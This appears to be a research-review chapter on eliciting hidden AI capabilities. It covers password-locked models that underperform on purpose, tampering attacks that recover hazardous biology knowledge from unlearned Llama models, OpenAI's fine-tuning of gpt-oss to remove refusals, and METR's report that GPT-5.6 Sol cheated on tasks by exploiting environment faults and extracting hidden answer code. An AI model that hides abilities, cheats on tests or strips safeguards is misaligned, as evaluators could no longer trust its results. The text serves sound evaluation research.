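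The researchers also tested whether fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from a single domain would unlock the others. For mathematics, this worked as well as training on every domain. It usually worked between mathematics and code too, although results on MMLU varied by subject. The transfer occurred even when each domain had its own password. However, demonstrations from a domain that had never been locked were not very effective, so an evaluator who trains on the wrong tasks could miss the hidden ability.

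Reinforcement learning can replace demonstrations when the evaluator can recognise a correct answer but not write one. In a version called expert iteration, the model produced 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining errors, provided that the locked model already gave a good answer sometimes. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and the search found too few correct solutions.

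Real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than password-locked ones. The locks follow a simple rule, and the researchers trained each locked model to use the hidden skill whenever it was given the password, which may have made the skill easier to bring out. In one experiment, very small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards by fine-tuning.

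### Revealing an ability or teaching it

A prompt attack leaves the target's weights unchanged, so any failure it finds is a failure of that target. Fine-tuning produces a different model, and a higher score may reflect an ability that the original already had or one that the training taught. If attackers in the threat model can do the same training, the new score is a valid lower bound on what they could achieve, whatever the source of the ability. The source matters when the evaluator wants to know what the unmodified model can do, or whether a developer has removed some dangerous knowledge.

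The password experiments mostly avoid this ambiguity because the hidden ability is there by construction, and a single demonstration is very unlikely to teach a model to program. For an ordinary model, the evaluator needs a control model that is similar but never had the ability, and must fine-tune it on the same data. Suppose the model under test rises from 25% to 65% and the control rises from 25% to 35%. The control gained 10 points by learning from the data, so roughly 30 of the tested model's 40 points probably come from ability it already had. This estimate assumes both models learn equally well from the data. If the tested model already knows related material, it may learn faster, in which case teaching accounts for more than 10 of its points.

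Another control is to fine-tune the model on data unrelated to the ability. If its score on a biology test rises after training on general encyclopaedia articles, the articles are unlikely to have taught it the biology. Che and colleagues included a test of this kind with Wikipedia text.

### Tampering with unlearned models

Che and colleagues studied unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct to remove hazardous biological knowledge and saved eight versions from each method. They also included one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65. They then ran five prompt attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and six tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or internal activations.

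The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that could be used to cause harm. Guessing would score about 25%. For each method, the table shows the version that best balanced losing this knowledge with keeping general ability.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
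| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Prompt attacks raised accuracy by just two points against representation rerouting, while tampering raised it by 40, so an evaluator who used only prompt attacks might conclude that the defense had worked. TAR was the most resistant to tampering, but the TAR model had trouble producing fluent text, so its resistance has little practical value.

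Most of the recovered knowledge was probably still in the models, because the fine-tuning attacks used very little training to teach a subject. They used no more than 128 examples and 16 weight updates, and a single update on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. But the strongest attacks trained the models on biology papers, so they may have retaught some of the material. Giving the same training to a model that had never learned the material would show how much the attacks taught.

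Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering attacks could help estimate a model's vulnerability to prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning usually gave a more cautious estimate of vulnerability than known prompt attacks did.

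That pattern doesn't make fine-tuning an upper bound on what prompts can achieve, because the prompt results are themselves lower bounds and a better prompt attack could exceed the fine-tuning score. On the original model, a prompt attack reached 75% and tampering only 71%. The 65 models all derive from one Llama model, and most are successive versions from the same training runs, so they provide much less evidence than 65 unrelated models would.

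Milder forms of tampering better predicted which models would be vulnerable to prompt attacks. The results of disturbing the activations, deleting some weights or fine-tuning on Wikipedia text correlated with those of prompt attacks. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the worst result from prompts, the correlation was 0.77 with prompt attacks alone and 0.83 with tampering included. This modestly increased the share of variation between models that the predictions explained, from 59% to 69%.

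The right use of a tampering score depends on who will have the weights. If a developer publishes them, or someone might steal them, attackers can fine-tune the model too, so the 66% for representation rerouting is a valid lower bound on what they could achieve. If outsiders can only send prompts through an API, the threat model excludes tampering, and the established lower bound is 28%. The 66% would overstate the demonstrated risk from API use, though it is a good reason to search harder for prompts. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which gives them some of the same power as people who hold the weights.

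### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI used fine-tuning to help decide whether to release the weights of its gpt-oss models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

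Removing refusals was a separate step from training in each domain. Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while preserving the model's general abilities. Reporting this version alongside the others helps show whether a low score reflects refusal or a lack of ability. On one set of long biology questions, the release model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the fully trained version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

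For biology, the researchers then trained the model to use a web browser and added specialised data. Scores rose substantially on many tests, mostly because the model no longer refused and could look things up. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill.

Training helped much less in cybersecurity. After practising on 264 hacking challenges, the model did slightly better on a held-out set of professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. On a harder test that simulated whole networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Neither having the model imitate successful solutions nor having it choose between several possible next steps added more than four percentage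 points.

Repeated attempts could help more. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues estimate from a fitted curve that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges with 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for vulnerabilities might be able to try that many times, but repeated attempts on a live system would increase the risk of detection. In biology, where the user may not recognise the right answer, the researchers had several copies of the model vote, but this did not improve the scores.

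Overall, the fine-tuned models scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on the company's own tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain.

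That conclusion requires an upper bound on capability, but fine-tuning gives only a lower bound. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability because their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also did not add back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The case for release therefore relies on the judgement that outsiders were unlikely to get much better results than OpenAI did with its own training methods. That judgement was reasonable in 2025, but published weights remain available while elicitation methods improve.

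The comparison with other open models is better supported. The researchers did not fine-tune those models, so the scores understate what attackers could get from them. Fine-tuning them too would have made gpt-oss stand out less, which strengthens the finding that its release added little to the biological capabilities already available.

### Trained investigators

An evaluator without access to the target model's weights can train a second model to find prompts that reveal the target's behaviour. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), by researchers at the AI lab Transluce, calls such a model an investigator. The evaluator describes a behaviour in words, such as making a particular false claim. One investigator proposes a response that fits the description, and another writes a prompt meant to make the target give that response.

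The investigators are trained first on supervised examples, then through several rounds of optimisation, including DPO, which IHO also uses to favour better prompts. A language model then judges whether the target showed the behaviour, using 25 samples for each description. Like the attackers described earlier, the investigators learn to write prompts during training, so they don't need a new search for each description.

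An investigator can't give the target a lasting new skill because the target's weights stay fixed, but a prompt can supply the ability being tested. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary. If a model translates words using the dictionary, that doesn't show it could translate them without it. An evaluator who uses investigators to test abilities therefore has to check that the prompts don't contain the answers.

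*AuditBench* (2026) tests investigations on models with known hidden behaviours. The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose Anthropic model. Some of its tools send the target many varied prompts, and others read or alter the target's internal activations. The investigator makes 16 runs on each target with each set of tools. Each run starts from scratch, so the search is not amortised as it is in Transluce's approach. But because the researchers know each target's hidden behaviour, they can measure how often an investigation misses it.

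### False successes in METR's time horizons

False successes can inflate a capability score, just as a judge's false positives can inflate an attack success rate. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, encountered this problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

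The estimate depends mainly on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is best suited to a lower bound, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, but any cheating METR failed to detect would make the 11.3 hours too high. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval becomes so wide. Counting them as successes gives a figure at least 24 times the standard one and credits Sol with work it did not do.

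Evaluators can prevent some cheating. In the gpt-oss study, researchers blocked websites that published solutions to the hacking challenges and saw no cheating with the browser. METR instead had to detect cheating in the results.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and that its software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on scores from other benchmarks, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The time-horizon test alone could not have supported the conclusion, because even a reliable lower bound of 11.3 hours would not rule out a much longer horizon.
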